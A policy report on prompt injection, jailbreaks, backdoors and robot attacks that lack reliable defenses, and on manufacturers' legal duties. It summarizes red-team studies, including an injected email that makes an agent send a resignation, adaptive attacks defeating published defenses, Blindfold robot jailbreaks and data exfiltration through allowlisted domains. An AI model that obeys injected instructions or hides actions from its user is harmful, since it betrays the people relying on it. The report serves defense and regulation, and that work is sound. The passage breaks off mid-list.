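# When a known attack on AI systems has no defense: duties, liability and the choices open to regulators

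## What does it mean to say that an attack has no known defense?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system do something its owner does not want, such as disclosing a confidential file. Engineers can stop many attacks outright, but for some, nobody has a technical measure that works reliably, even though researchers have published the method, measured how often it succeeds and tried many remedies. The best-known example is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Manufacturers knowingly sell products with this weakness, so regulators and courts have to decide what to require of a company that cannot repair a known defect.

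In this report, a "defense" is a technical measure that stops an attack, and a "legal defense" is an argument a company uses to defeat a lawsuit. An attack has "no known defense" when no known measure stops its whole class, meaning the family of attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness. Engineers can usually block a particular malicious email once they have seen it, but other attacks in the class will still work.

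### Why a patch does not remove the weakness

Security teams are used to flaws that somebody can repair. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain in *Securing AI* that usually a programmer has made a mistake, someone discovers it, the programmer corrects a small part of the code, and users install the correction, or "patch". A learned model's behavior comes from data, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining is sometimes an option, but Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, warn that it can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and may not be feasible at all. Ordinary computers can also have flaws that are hard to fix. Spectre and Meltdown were hardware flaws, and Lohn and Hoffman recall that the fixes came slowly and slowed the machines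 down.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack that security professionals have known for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command, and may extract or alter the entire database. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

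A large language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. All of these measures add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make, and he sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

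David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can induce to use privileges the outsider lacks. The designer's task is then to restrict what the model can do. Such a restriction is a compensating control, which leaves the flaw in place but limits who can exploit it or what harm follows. The risk left after all measures have been taken is the residual risk. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

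The history of SQL injection also shows that a defense can exist without being used. Attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. A company breached through SQL injection today can hardly argue that no defense existed. It could at least argue this about prompt injection, though much would depend on what it meant by "no defense".

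### Two products

This section uses two imaginary products as examples. The first is an office assistant, a language model that reads a company's incoming email, summarizes it, drafts replies and can send them. An outsider can attack it just by sending an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a test of this kind of attack. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

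The second is a warehouse robot that moves pallets and takes spoken instructions. A learned model turns whatever the microphone picks up into movements, and it may act on a stranger's voice, or a recording, as it would on the supervisor's. Here the harm can be physical, such as a crushed foot. The robot also differs from the assistant in a way that matters to a regulator, because its manufacturer can fit a speed limiter and an emergency stop that work without the model. The stop is purely a compensating control, since it protects people however the model processes the words.

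### Four claims behind one phrase

Sometimes an attack has no known defense only because nobody has tried to build one, which is more common than it sounds. Musser and colleagues noted in 2023 that, by some counts, research on attacks against machine learning and defenses against them made up less than 1 percent of academic AI research, and that most of it concerned a few kinds of attack. If the robot's manufacturer has never tested what a recorded voice does to its product, the missing defense is a gap in the manufacturer's work. The fitting legal response is a duty to investigate, perhaps with a hold on sales until the results are in. There is no basis yet for a permanent ban or for leniency, because no one knows how hard the problem is.

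A second claim is that defenses exist but work only against attackers who do not adapt. An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and changes the attack to get around it. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that defenses tuned to a fixed set of attacks often do worse against adaptive or unfamiliar ones, and David C explains that lists of forbidden phrases are weak because an attacker can endlessly reword the same instruction. A manufacturer may therefore truthfully report a low attack success rate (the share of attempts in a test in which the attacker reaches the goal) and still have shown very little, if the testers used old attacks. A regulator can accept only tests with adaptive attackers and act against advertising that promises more than those tests support. It has no reason yet to conclude that the product must be withdrawn, since a poor test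 is little evidence of how much risk would remain with a better defense or a compensating control.

Prompt injection as a whole fits a third description best: defenses reduce the attacker's success but do not end it. OpenAI writes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams, but it continues to train its agent against newly discovered attacks and expects the risk to fall. The admission deserves some weight because it runs against OpenAI's commercial interest, which the forecast does not. Partial defenses can also reduce accuracy. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to protect image classifiers in which the winning entry's accuracy dropped from 79 to 62 percent, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Under this third description, the law has to consider how much risk remains. It can require the defenses that help, add compensating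 controls, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a given use. The risk may be acceptable when a model summarizes newsletters but not when it can send client files. Withdrawal therefore requires a finding about harm, not just evidence that attacks sometimes succeed.

The last and strongest claim is that a complete defense is provably impossible. Several recent papers offer proofs, each with conditions that a lawyer should read before relying on it.

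Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a standard model converts trusted instructions and untrusted text into vectors in the same space. If an observer sees only one such vector and both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in identifying its source is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap. The word "send" has the same initial vector in a developer's instruction and in a stranger's email, so the distributions overlap and the error cannot reach zero. Because untrusted text also feeds into the same computation that decides on refusals and tool use, they argue that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee perfect prevention. The argument is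 weakest for the model's later internal states, which reflect context, because there they assume the overlap and do not derive it. They also exempt designs that keep control separate, including an external program that decides whether the model may use a tool. For example, if an office assistant's mail server blocks attachments sent outside the company, the theorem does not apply to that action.

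In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a narrower device, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They show that no wrapper can treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe all at once. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold. A series of safe prompts can get closer and closer to a prompt that is exactly on the threshold and therefore not safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, and because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave the borderline prompt unchanged too. One borderline prompt is a minor failure. To show that a whole region of dangerous prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition, that danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. Their result does not cover filters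 that block prompts outright, checks on the output, better training or human review.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a third proof, which does apply to filters that block prompts. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, language models can be built for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It does not establish that any product on sale is such a model.

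Given these proofs, a regulator should stop granting time to wait for a perfect patch inside the model, and should ask why the manufacturer did not choose a design to which the proofs do not apply. The proofs do not justify banning language models altogether. They also do not give manufacturers a general excuse, because a proof that perfection is unattainable does not show how much safer the product could have been.

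The exempted designs show that a manufacturer can always stop the office assistant from sending harmful mail by removing its ability to send mail. The phrase "no known defense" tends to hide this option. David C passes on a rule of this kind, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. According to The Record, the rule's proponent conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The industry therefore lacks a defense that leaves the product as useful as before, and engineers cannot settle alone how much usefulness to give up.

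### The regulatory problem

Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, to achieve an outcome, from a duty of effort, to take appropriate steps towards it. Safety legislation contains both. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted for products with digital elements, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. It also requires, where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment, that products be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read strictly and on its own, this second requirement is a duty of result. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) raises the question of who must know of the vulnerability. Manufacturers cannot avoid the duty by claiming that prompt injection is unknown, since they publish posts about it themselves.

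If a rule demands a product free of known flaws and no manufacturer can supply one, manufacturers can comply only by not selling the product or by selling a much more limited one. The rule then works as a ban that the legislature may never have debated. Some people would accept that outcome for certain uses. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) includes not using the technology in certain situations among its solutions. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has told AI companies not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, though he was speaking about a different danger, agents that escape from test environments (TechRadar, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). Alternatively, every company might sell anyway, and the regulator might enforce the rule against whichever one has had the worst publicity.

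A duty of effort avoids this problem but has its own weakness. When no measure fully works, it is hard to say which steps are appropriate, and a manufacturer that did very little can argue that complete protection was impossible. The duty requires nothing definite unless someone specifies the steps, and to do that they must know who is able to take them.

### Who controls what

| Actor | Office assistant | Warehouse robot |
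|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: places the product on the market under its own name | Model and training; which actions are possible at all; default settings; warnings | The same, plus speed limits and an emergency stop independent of the model |
| Deployer: uses the system in its own work | Which mailboxes and files the assistant can reach; whether a person approves outgoing mail | Where the robot runs; who may come near it or speak to it |
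| User: the employee at the keyboard or on the floor | Wording of the request; whether to confirm an action | Which orders to give; when to press the stop |
| Regulator | Whether to bar automatic sending, or order withdrawal | Whether to require a barrier between robot and staff, or order a recall |
| Court | Who compensates the client whose documents leaked | Who compensates the injured worker |

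Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables units already in use. Courts usually become involved after the harm and decide who pays for it. The client and the worker may have had no say in any of the earlier choices.

The deployer's controls do little good unless it knows about the weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers (its term for manufacturers) of high-risk systems to tell deployers about known or foreseeable conditions that could affect the system's behavior. How much responsibility should then shift away from the provider is disputed. Lohn and Hoffman expected it to shift from vendors to users and their security teams, because vendors would often be unable to secure what they sell. OpenAI also puts some responsibility on users by advising them to stay logged out of accounts the task does not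 need, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to deal with the inbox as it sees fit. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams moves responsibility onto users. A company can train its staff to recognize a fraudulent email, but that training does not change how the model processes one. The objection is sound about the cause of the attack but weaker about the damage, because the deployer decided whether the assistant could open the tax files.

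## Which known attacks on AI systems have no reliable defense?

How much a law can sensibly demand of a manufacturer depends on the strength of the evidence that nobody can stop the attack. That evidence is extensive for prompt injection but much more limited for hidden backdoors and attacks on robots, where a manufacturer may be able to claim "no known defense" only because researchers have done little work on the problem.

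### Prompt injection

The inventors of a defense usually test it themselves on a fixed collection of known attacks, and report that almost none succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by fourteen researchers, including several at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve recent defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The published attack success rates for most of the twelve had been near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

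Ten of the twelve defenses were tested against prompt injection and the other two against jailbreaks. Two of the ten only change the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text in case the model is no longer following it. StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors, separate programs that scan text and block whatever looks like an injection. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails.

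Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96 percent of the time, up from a reported 2 percent. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks, yet the attackers got the model to perform their task instead of the assigned one with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

For the other seven, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work such as handling messages and travel bookings. The table gives their results for two models. The "fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard injection text. The adaptive attacker is a program that revises its text based on the result of each try, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

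| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
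| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, with or without an added defense, but the adaptive attacker beat the undefended model in three out of four scenarios. The first column also matters, because a detector can look strong by blocking a lot of harmless text. PIGuard did best against the adaptive attacker on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defense.

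Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defenses based on wording do not make the model more robust. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini do not fully support this, since Spotlighting cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone does not explain a drop that large. However, the researchers warn that results vary a lot between runs of their search program, and they expect a bigger budget to raise the figure again.

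They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge without being told which model they were attacking or whether a defense was in place. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded 69 percent of the time. Pooling the results of several hundred people gives them somewhat of an advantage, but the best individual who attempted all 29 still reached 75 percent. Most individual submissions failed, and MELON reduced the share that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 percent.

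The attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack. The search program had access to a detector's confidence score and could try again, whereas somebody who emails an office assistant may never learn whether the email worked. Security researchers deliberately grant the attacker these advantages so that a good result reflects a strong defense rather than a weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked in most of their scenarios. *The Attacker Moves Second* is therefore strong evidence about measures added to an otherwise unrestricted agent, but it cannot support a claim that no defense works.

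The results of another competition look far more reassuring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and in nearly all scenarios keep any sign of this out of the agent's reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

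Much of the gap between 8.5 percent and 100 percent for the same model comes from how each study counted successes. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as lost if any of up to 800 tries succeeded, whereas Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an attacker with a 0.5 percent chance per attempt would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others, but successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so it helped to keep trying. The denominator also matters within the competition data, where the 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 that participants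 submitted for judging.

The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models is a problem for a manufacturer whose model ranks near the bottom. A competitor was evidently able to stop far more prompt injection, even if nobody can stop all of it.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizer, Gray Swan, held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with scenarios meant to be as hard as the real tasks that frontier models can now do. A regulator deciding a case today should ask for a model's result in the latest round and give the 2025 figures little weight.

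Researchers have made little progress in removing the cause by making models keep instructions separate from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why partial success would be fragile: if the separation works only with some probability, an attacker can use a program to search for inputs on which it fails. Even complete separation would probably not stop every attack. An email that falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank account, for example, contains no instruction to separate out. The buffer overflow, an old flaw that lets an attacker's data run as code, is a more hopeful precedent. According to Pant and colleagues, engineers took roughly three decades to contain it, using several layers of protection, none of which was enough alone.

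The measurements show that defenses make prompt injection succeed less often but do not stop it. Many products sold as defenses, however, do little once the attacker adapts.

### Jailbreaks and the limits of filters

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to produce something its manufacturer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Nasr and colleagues got past the two jailbreak defenses they tested almost every time. RPO, which adds a specially optimized prompt, let through 96 or 98 percent of attacks depending on the method, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, let through all of them. Pant and colleagues cite a different study in which 54.2 percent of attacks got past Circuit Breakers. The success rate of a defense depends on the attacker it faces.

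These experiments show that particular defenses failed. The proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* covers a whole type of defense, the filter that blocks harmful prompts, but only under certain assumptions.

The proof concerns an untrusted model with a filter in front of it. The filter can query the model during training but cannot look inside it. It must run significantly faster than the model, because anyone with the computing power for an equally powerful filter could use it for a trustworthy model instead. The filter must also accept almost all harmless prompts, since one that rejects everything is useless. The proof assumes that harmless prompts vary greatly and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve.

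The argument starts from a program that writes harmless prompts. Such a program makes random choices as it goes, for instance between two equally natural words. An attacker can substitute a time-lock puzzle for those random choices and hide a harmful instruction inside it. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the choices from the wording, solves the puzzle and obeys the instruction. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the attacker's choices from random ones. For any such filter *F*, therefore,

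Pr[*F* accepts an attack prompt] ≈ Pr[*F* accepts a harmless prompt].

A filter that accepts 99 percent of harmless prompts must accept about 99 percent of these attacks as well.

The researchers built this model for the purpose and concede that its behavior may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses often become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that seemed to be a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a fair reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it does not show that a given chatbot would obey such a prompt.

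The paper also covers filters on the model's output, which can fail even when they have more computing power than the model. This result applies only when harm is hard to recognize; otherwise, according to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build. Any filter may fail to detect a subtly discriminatory business plan, but one can be built to detect an email that sends a client's file to an unknown recipient. The harms from the office assistant that would most worry a regulator are often easy to recognize.

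The measurements support the claim that the tested jailbreak defenses fail against attackers who adapt. The stronger claim, that a complete defense is impossible, has support only for filters on some conceivable models.

### Adversarial examples, poisoned data and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of stray road markings that could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic. Researchers have worked on this problem for over a decade, but Nasr and colleagues report that simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. One method did make models meaningfully more robust. It generates new attacks against the model throughout training, so that the model always learns from the strongest ones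 available, but it protects only against the kinds of alteration used in training. This defense, too, makes attacks succeed less often without stopping them, and it has a longer research history than any defense available for language models.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input triggers it. Nasr and colleagues run no tests of poisoning themselves, but cite earlier studies in which attackers got around the published defenses. Those studies show that some defenses failed against attackers who adapted, but fall well short of showing that no defense helps.

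*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* includes a variant of its theorem that is relevant to backdoors, though the paper discusses it in other terms. A deliberately planted backdoor could amount to a secret key shared between the model and the attacker. In that case, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can pick out the triggering prompts, even if the filter is slower than the model. A buyer therefore cannot make such a model safe by screening its inputs. The manufacturer can do more to prevent the attack, because a poisoner must first get at the training data or the training process, and the manufacturer decides where its data comes from and who has access to the model. If a manufacturer cannot say where its model came from, its plea that no defense exists should carry little weight.

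NIST assesses all these attack classes together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's current taxonomy of attacks and mitigations and, according to NIST's summary, discusses the limitations of some existing mitigations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the agency sees significant challenges in mitigating attacks on AI and has urged researchers to develop better mitigations. When NIST announced an earlier edition of the taxonomy, it said that developers had no foolproof defense. A manufacturer can fairly cite these statements to show that the flaw does not by itself prove carelessness. They are less useful for deciding what the manufacturer should have done, because "limited" could describe a mitigation that blocks nine attacks in ten or one that blocks none.

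### Robots that carry out harmful actions

*Embodied AI*, a policy review by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), points out that robots controlled by language models inherit the models' susceptibility to jailbreaks. The robots also have a weakness of their own, because a sequence of movements can hurt someone even when the description of each movement sounds harmless. A safety check that covers only the descriptions will miss the danger.

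Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, measured the problem with an automated attack called Blindfold. They assumed an attacker who can give the robot orders by voice or text in a place such as a factory or a shopping mall, much like a stranger near the warehouse robot. The main experiments used 187 harmful instructions in a simulated household and eight models, all old by the standards of late 2026: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 14B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

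In this study "attack success" means that an instruction got past the safety checks. A separate figure records how many of those instructions the robot then carried out. With a safeguard in place, more than 80 percent got past the checks on every model. On GPT-4o it was 93.2 percent, compared with 27.4 percent when the researchers gave the same instructions openly. The simulated robot carried out 77.6 percent of the instructions that got through, so about 72 percent of all attempts ended in the intended harm. (Elsewhere the paper gives 74.5 percent as the highest execution rate for any model, so the last figure is approximate.)

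In the physical trial, GPT-4o controlled a robotic arm, with a toy standing in for the person and water for a toxic liquid. The researchers switched on the arm's built-in safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles. Of 20 instructions, 18 got past the checks and the arm carried out 12, including one to clip the "user's" hair. With only 20 trials, the true execution rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The researchers also made the task easier by telling the model where each object was. Still, the trial suggests that a speed limiter offers only partial protection, because it makes a blow less severe but doesn't stop a gripper from slowly closing on someone's hair. The researchers did not test a barrier, or a sensor that stops the arm when a person comes near.

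The researchers tested three further defenses in simulation, all designed for language models and adapted to robots. Llama-Guard, a filter, reduced the Blindfold attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 93.2 to 86.1 percent. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its words, reduced it to 88.7 percent. VeriSafe, which checks the model's planned actions against formal safety rules, reduced it the most, to 76.5 percent. That is a drop of 16.7 percentage points, or 17.9 percent in relative terms.

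None of the three was built to judge the physical consequences of a robot's movements. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports much better results for a defense that checks each proposed action against the robot's observations and past actions. Under jailbreak attack, its measure of harmful execution fell to an average of 5.22 percent. However, the attack used role-playing prompts, which were much less effective than Blindfold in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Until somebody attacks RoboSafe with full knowledge of how it works, the 5.22 percent figure deserves no more trust than the near-zero figures that *The Attacker Moves Second* overturned.

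Hardly anyone has tried to build defenses for robots. Huang and colleagues recommend defenses that reason about physical effects, and VeriSafe's partial success suggests that this approach is worth pursuing. This evidence justifies a duty to investigate, but it does not yet justify treating the problem as insoluble.

### A claim of impossibility that does not hold up

Some people already treat it as insoluble. Failure-First, a research project that publishes its reports on its own website, describes a "defense impossibility triangle" for robots. The claim is that three layers of protection all fail: checks on text, refusal to act, and the evaluation that should reveal when the other two have failed. The project multiplies three failure rates and arrives at a 23.2 percent chance that an attack gets past everything:

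0.753 × 1.000 × 0.308 = 0.232.

The last factor should be the rate of missed attacks, meaning the share of real attacks that the automated grader fails to flag. The project used the grader's false-alarm rate instead. It gave the grader 39 harmless records of model behavior, and the grader wrongly flagged 12 of them, or 30.8 percent. The rate of missed attacks cannot be calculated from that figure. A grader that flagged everything would miss no attacks, but its false-alarm rate would be 100 percent, so it would be scored as a complete failure of evaluation under this formula.

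The first factor, which comes from Blindfold, contains a smaller error. The project treated VeriSafe's 17.9 percent reduction as percentage points and subtracted it, which gave 75.3 percent. Huang and colleagues measured 76.5 percent.

The middle factor assumes that the robot's model never refuses, because none of the 58 records contained an outright refusal. That result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 5 percent. More seriously, the grader had classed 15 of the 58 as responses to harmless queries, where there was nothing to refuse. The project reports that one of its two graders was right about 70 percent of the time and the other 15 percent, and that they agreed on only 32 percent of cases. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the layers fail independently, which the project says is untrue of the first two.

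In a follow-up that offers a "proof sketch", Failure-First states that its argument is not a formal proof and applies only to defenses that work on text alone. That narrower claim is reasonable, and Blindfold supports it. But relying on text alone is poor design, and a manufacturer could add a defense that monitors the robot's movements. The claim therefore doesn't excuse the manufacturer or give a regulator grounds for a ban.

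### From test results to real losses

The expected loss from an attack class is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the average harm of a success. The experiments measure only the chance of success, under conditions that favor the attacker, so a high success rate does not mean that people are suffering heavy losses. Dziemian and colleagues let participants read the conversation they were interrupting and told them exactly which action to trigger. They describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, and say explicitly that the results do not represent the frequency of real attacks.

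The weakness also exists outside the laboratory. The same paper cites a series of demonstrations from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers carried out prompt injection against products in use. A researcher's demonstration proves that a criminal could do the same, which is enough to make the risk foreseeable. Neither competition collected data on how many criminals have done so or how much harm they did to their victims. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after the introduction of AI-controlled robots, but they discuss these as accidents, and an accident rate does not measure how often robots are attacked.

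Counting incidents will not settle the matter quickly either, because the victim may not notice a successful attack. In the competition's email scenario, the user receives an ordinary inbox summary and has no reason to suspect that the agent has hidden a deadline. If the office assistant leaks a file without the user noticing, the company may find out months later or never, and may blame an employee. A small number of reported losses is therefore weak evidence that losses are small. A manufacturer that relies on such a number should have to show that it could have detected an attack from its logs.

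### What to require before accepting that no defense exists

The burden of proof should lie with the manufacturer that asks for leniency, since it knows the product and has the most to gain. It should name the attack class, the harm and the product version, and list the defenses it tried and those it rejected. The list must include designs that restrict what the system can do. The manufacturer should also compare its product with the most resistant competitor, because a manufacturer whose model fails seventeen times as often as another has not reached the limit of what is possible.

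The tests must use adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defense in the system, and their results suggest using automated attacks as well, because neither method finds everything. The manufacturer should report how the attackers' success rate rises with the number of attempts, since a single percentage can make the same model look either safe or hopeless. It should also report the share of ordinary work the product still completes with the defense switched on. Small companies will object to the cost of this testing. However, the prize funds of the two competitions were only $20,000 and $40,000, not counting staff and computing, and companies that build on the same underlying model could share a test of that model and pay separately only for testing what they have added.

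Someone also has to check the automated grading of attacks, because the graders are themselves models and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A regulator should ask for the grader's rates of false alarms and missed attacks, measured on cases that people have labelled. If the manufacturer relies on a theorem, it should show that its product meets each of the theorem's assumptions, including the assumption that the only available defense is of the type the theorem covers.

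Even a good file supports only a provisional finding. Nasr and colleagues say of their own field that testing can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust. Nor does the failure of twelve defenses prove that a thirteenth will fail. The finding should therefore lapse after a fixed period, or earlier if the manufacturer changes the model or someone publishes a defense that survives adaptive testing. On the present evidence, the maker of an office assistant could probably obtain such a finding for prompt injection as a whole, though not for each harmful action the assistant might take. The maker of the warehouse robot could not, and the regulator should send the maker back to test a defense that accounts for how the robot's movements affect the people around it.

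## What can a manufacturer do when it cannot fix the flaw?

A manufacturer that cannot stop prompt injection can still limit the harm from a successful injection. It first has to find out whether its product is affected and how much harm could follow. It can then remove functions, add limits and write a warning, before judging whether the remaining risk is small enough to sell the product.

### Confirming the flaw and estimating the worst outcome

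The manufacturer has to attack its own product to find out whether it is vulnerable, because neither a published attack on the underlying language model nor a good test score for that model can establish this. The tests have to use the settings customers will use and cover every route by which an outsider's text can get in. For the office assistant, those routes include emails, attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents. If no attack succeeds, the result is some evidence about the version tested but says little about the next one, which may run on a different model.

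David C suggests estimating the worst outcome by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, divides the estimate into three parts. The "reachable surface" is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that is still possible with the controls in force. The "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing the agent can finish before an independent decision is required. An AI office assistant that sends email without approval can leak a client's file. If a person must approve each message, the assistant can only complete a draft by that route. The guide warns, however, that requiring approval to send a message does not undo what the agent has already read, and the information may still get out by another permitted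 route.

The manufacturer should leave the likelihood of an attack out of its first estimate of the harm. Likelihood matters when the manufacturer decides whether to sell, but it is poorly measured, and a manufacturer that multiplies a severe harm by a low guessed probability may never examine the harm closely.

### Removing one of three properties

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", described a dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which the attack had worked since 2023. The makers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel used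 to send the data out, so the theft failed even if the model obeyed the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- (A) it processes untrusted input;
- (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- (C) it can change something or communicate externally.

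An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third property because it also covers changes such as deleting a file.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant with one of three restrictions. The first lets it read mail only from trusted senders, which keeps out strangers but not a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account. The second denies it access to the real mailbox, which makes it useless for this job. The third lets it read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most offices would probably choose the third, since it still saves them the reading and most of the writing.

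Some harms need only two parts of the trifecta. A planted email made OpenAI's agent send a resignation without stealing anything, and hiding the contract deadline in Dziemian and colleagues' competition needed no outside communication. The Rule of Two would have required supervision in both cases, because the agent could work in a private mailbox and change things there. It is therefore the better test for an office assistant, although Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows it can still give its user false information.

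In other reported attacks, the third property was present although the maker had restricted it. Willison's notes, collected in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, include three from 2026:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved internet addresses, but the security firm PromptArmor got files out through one of them.
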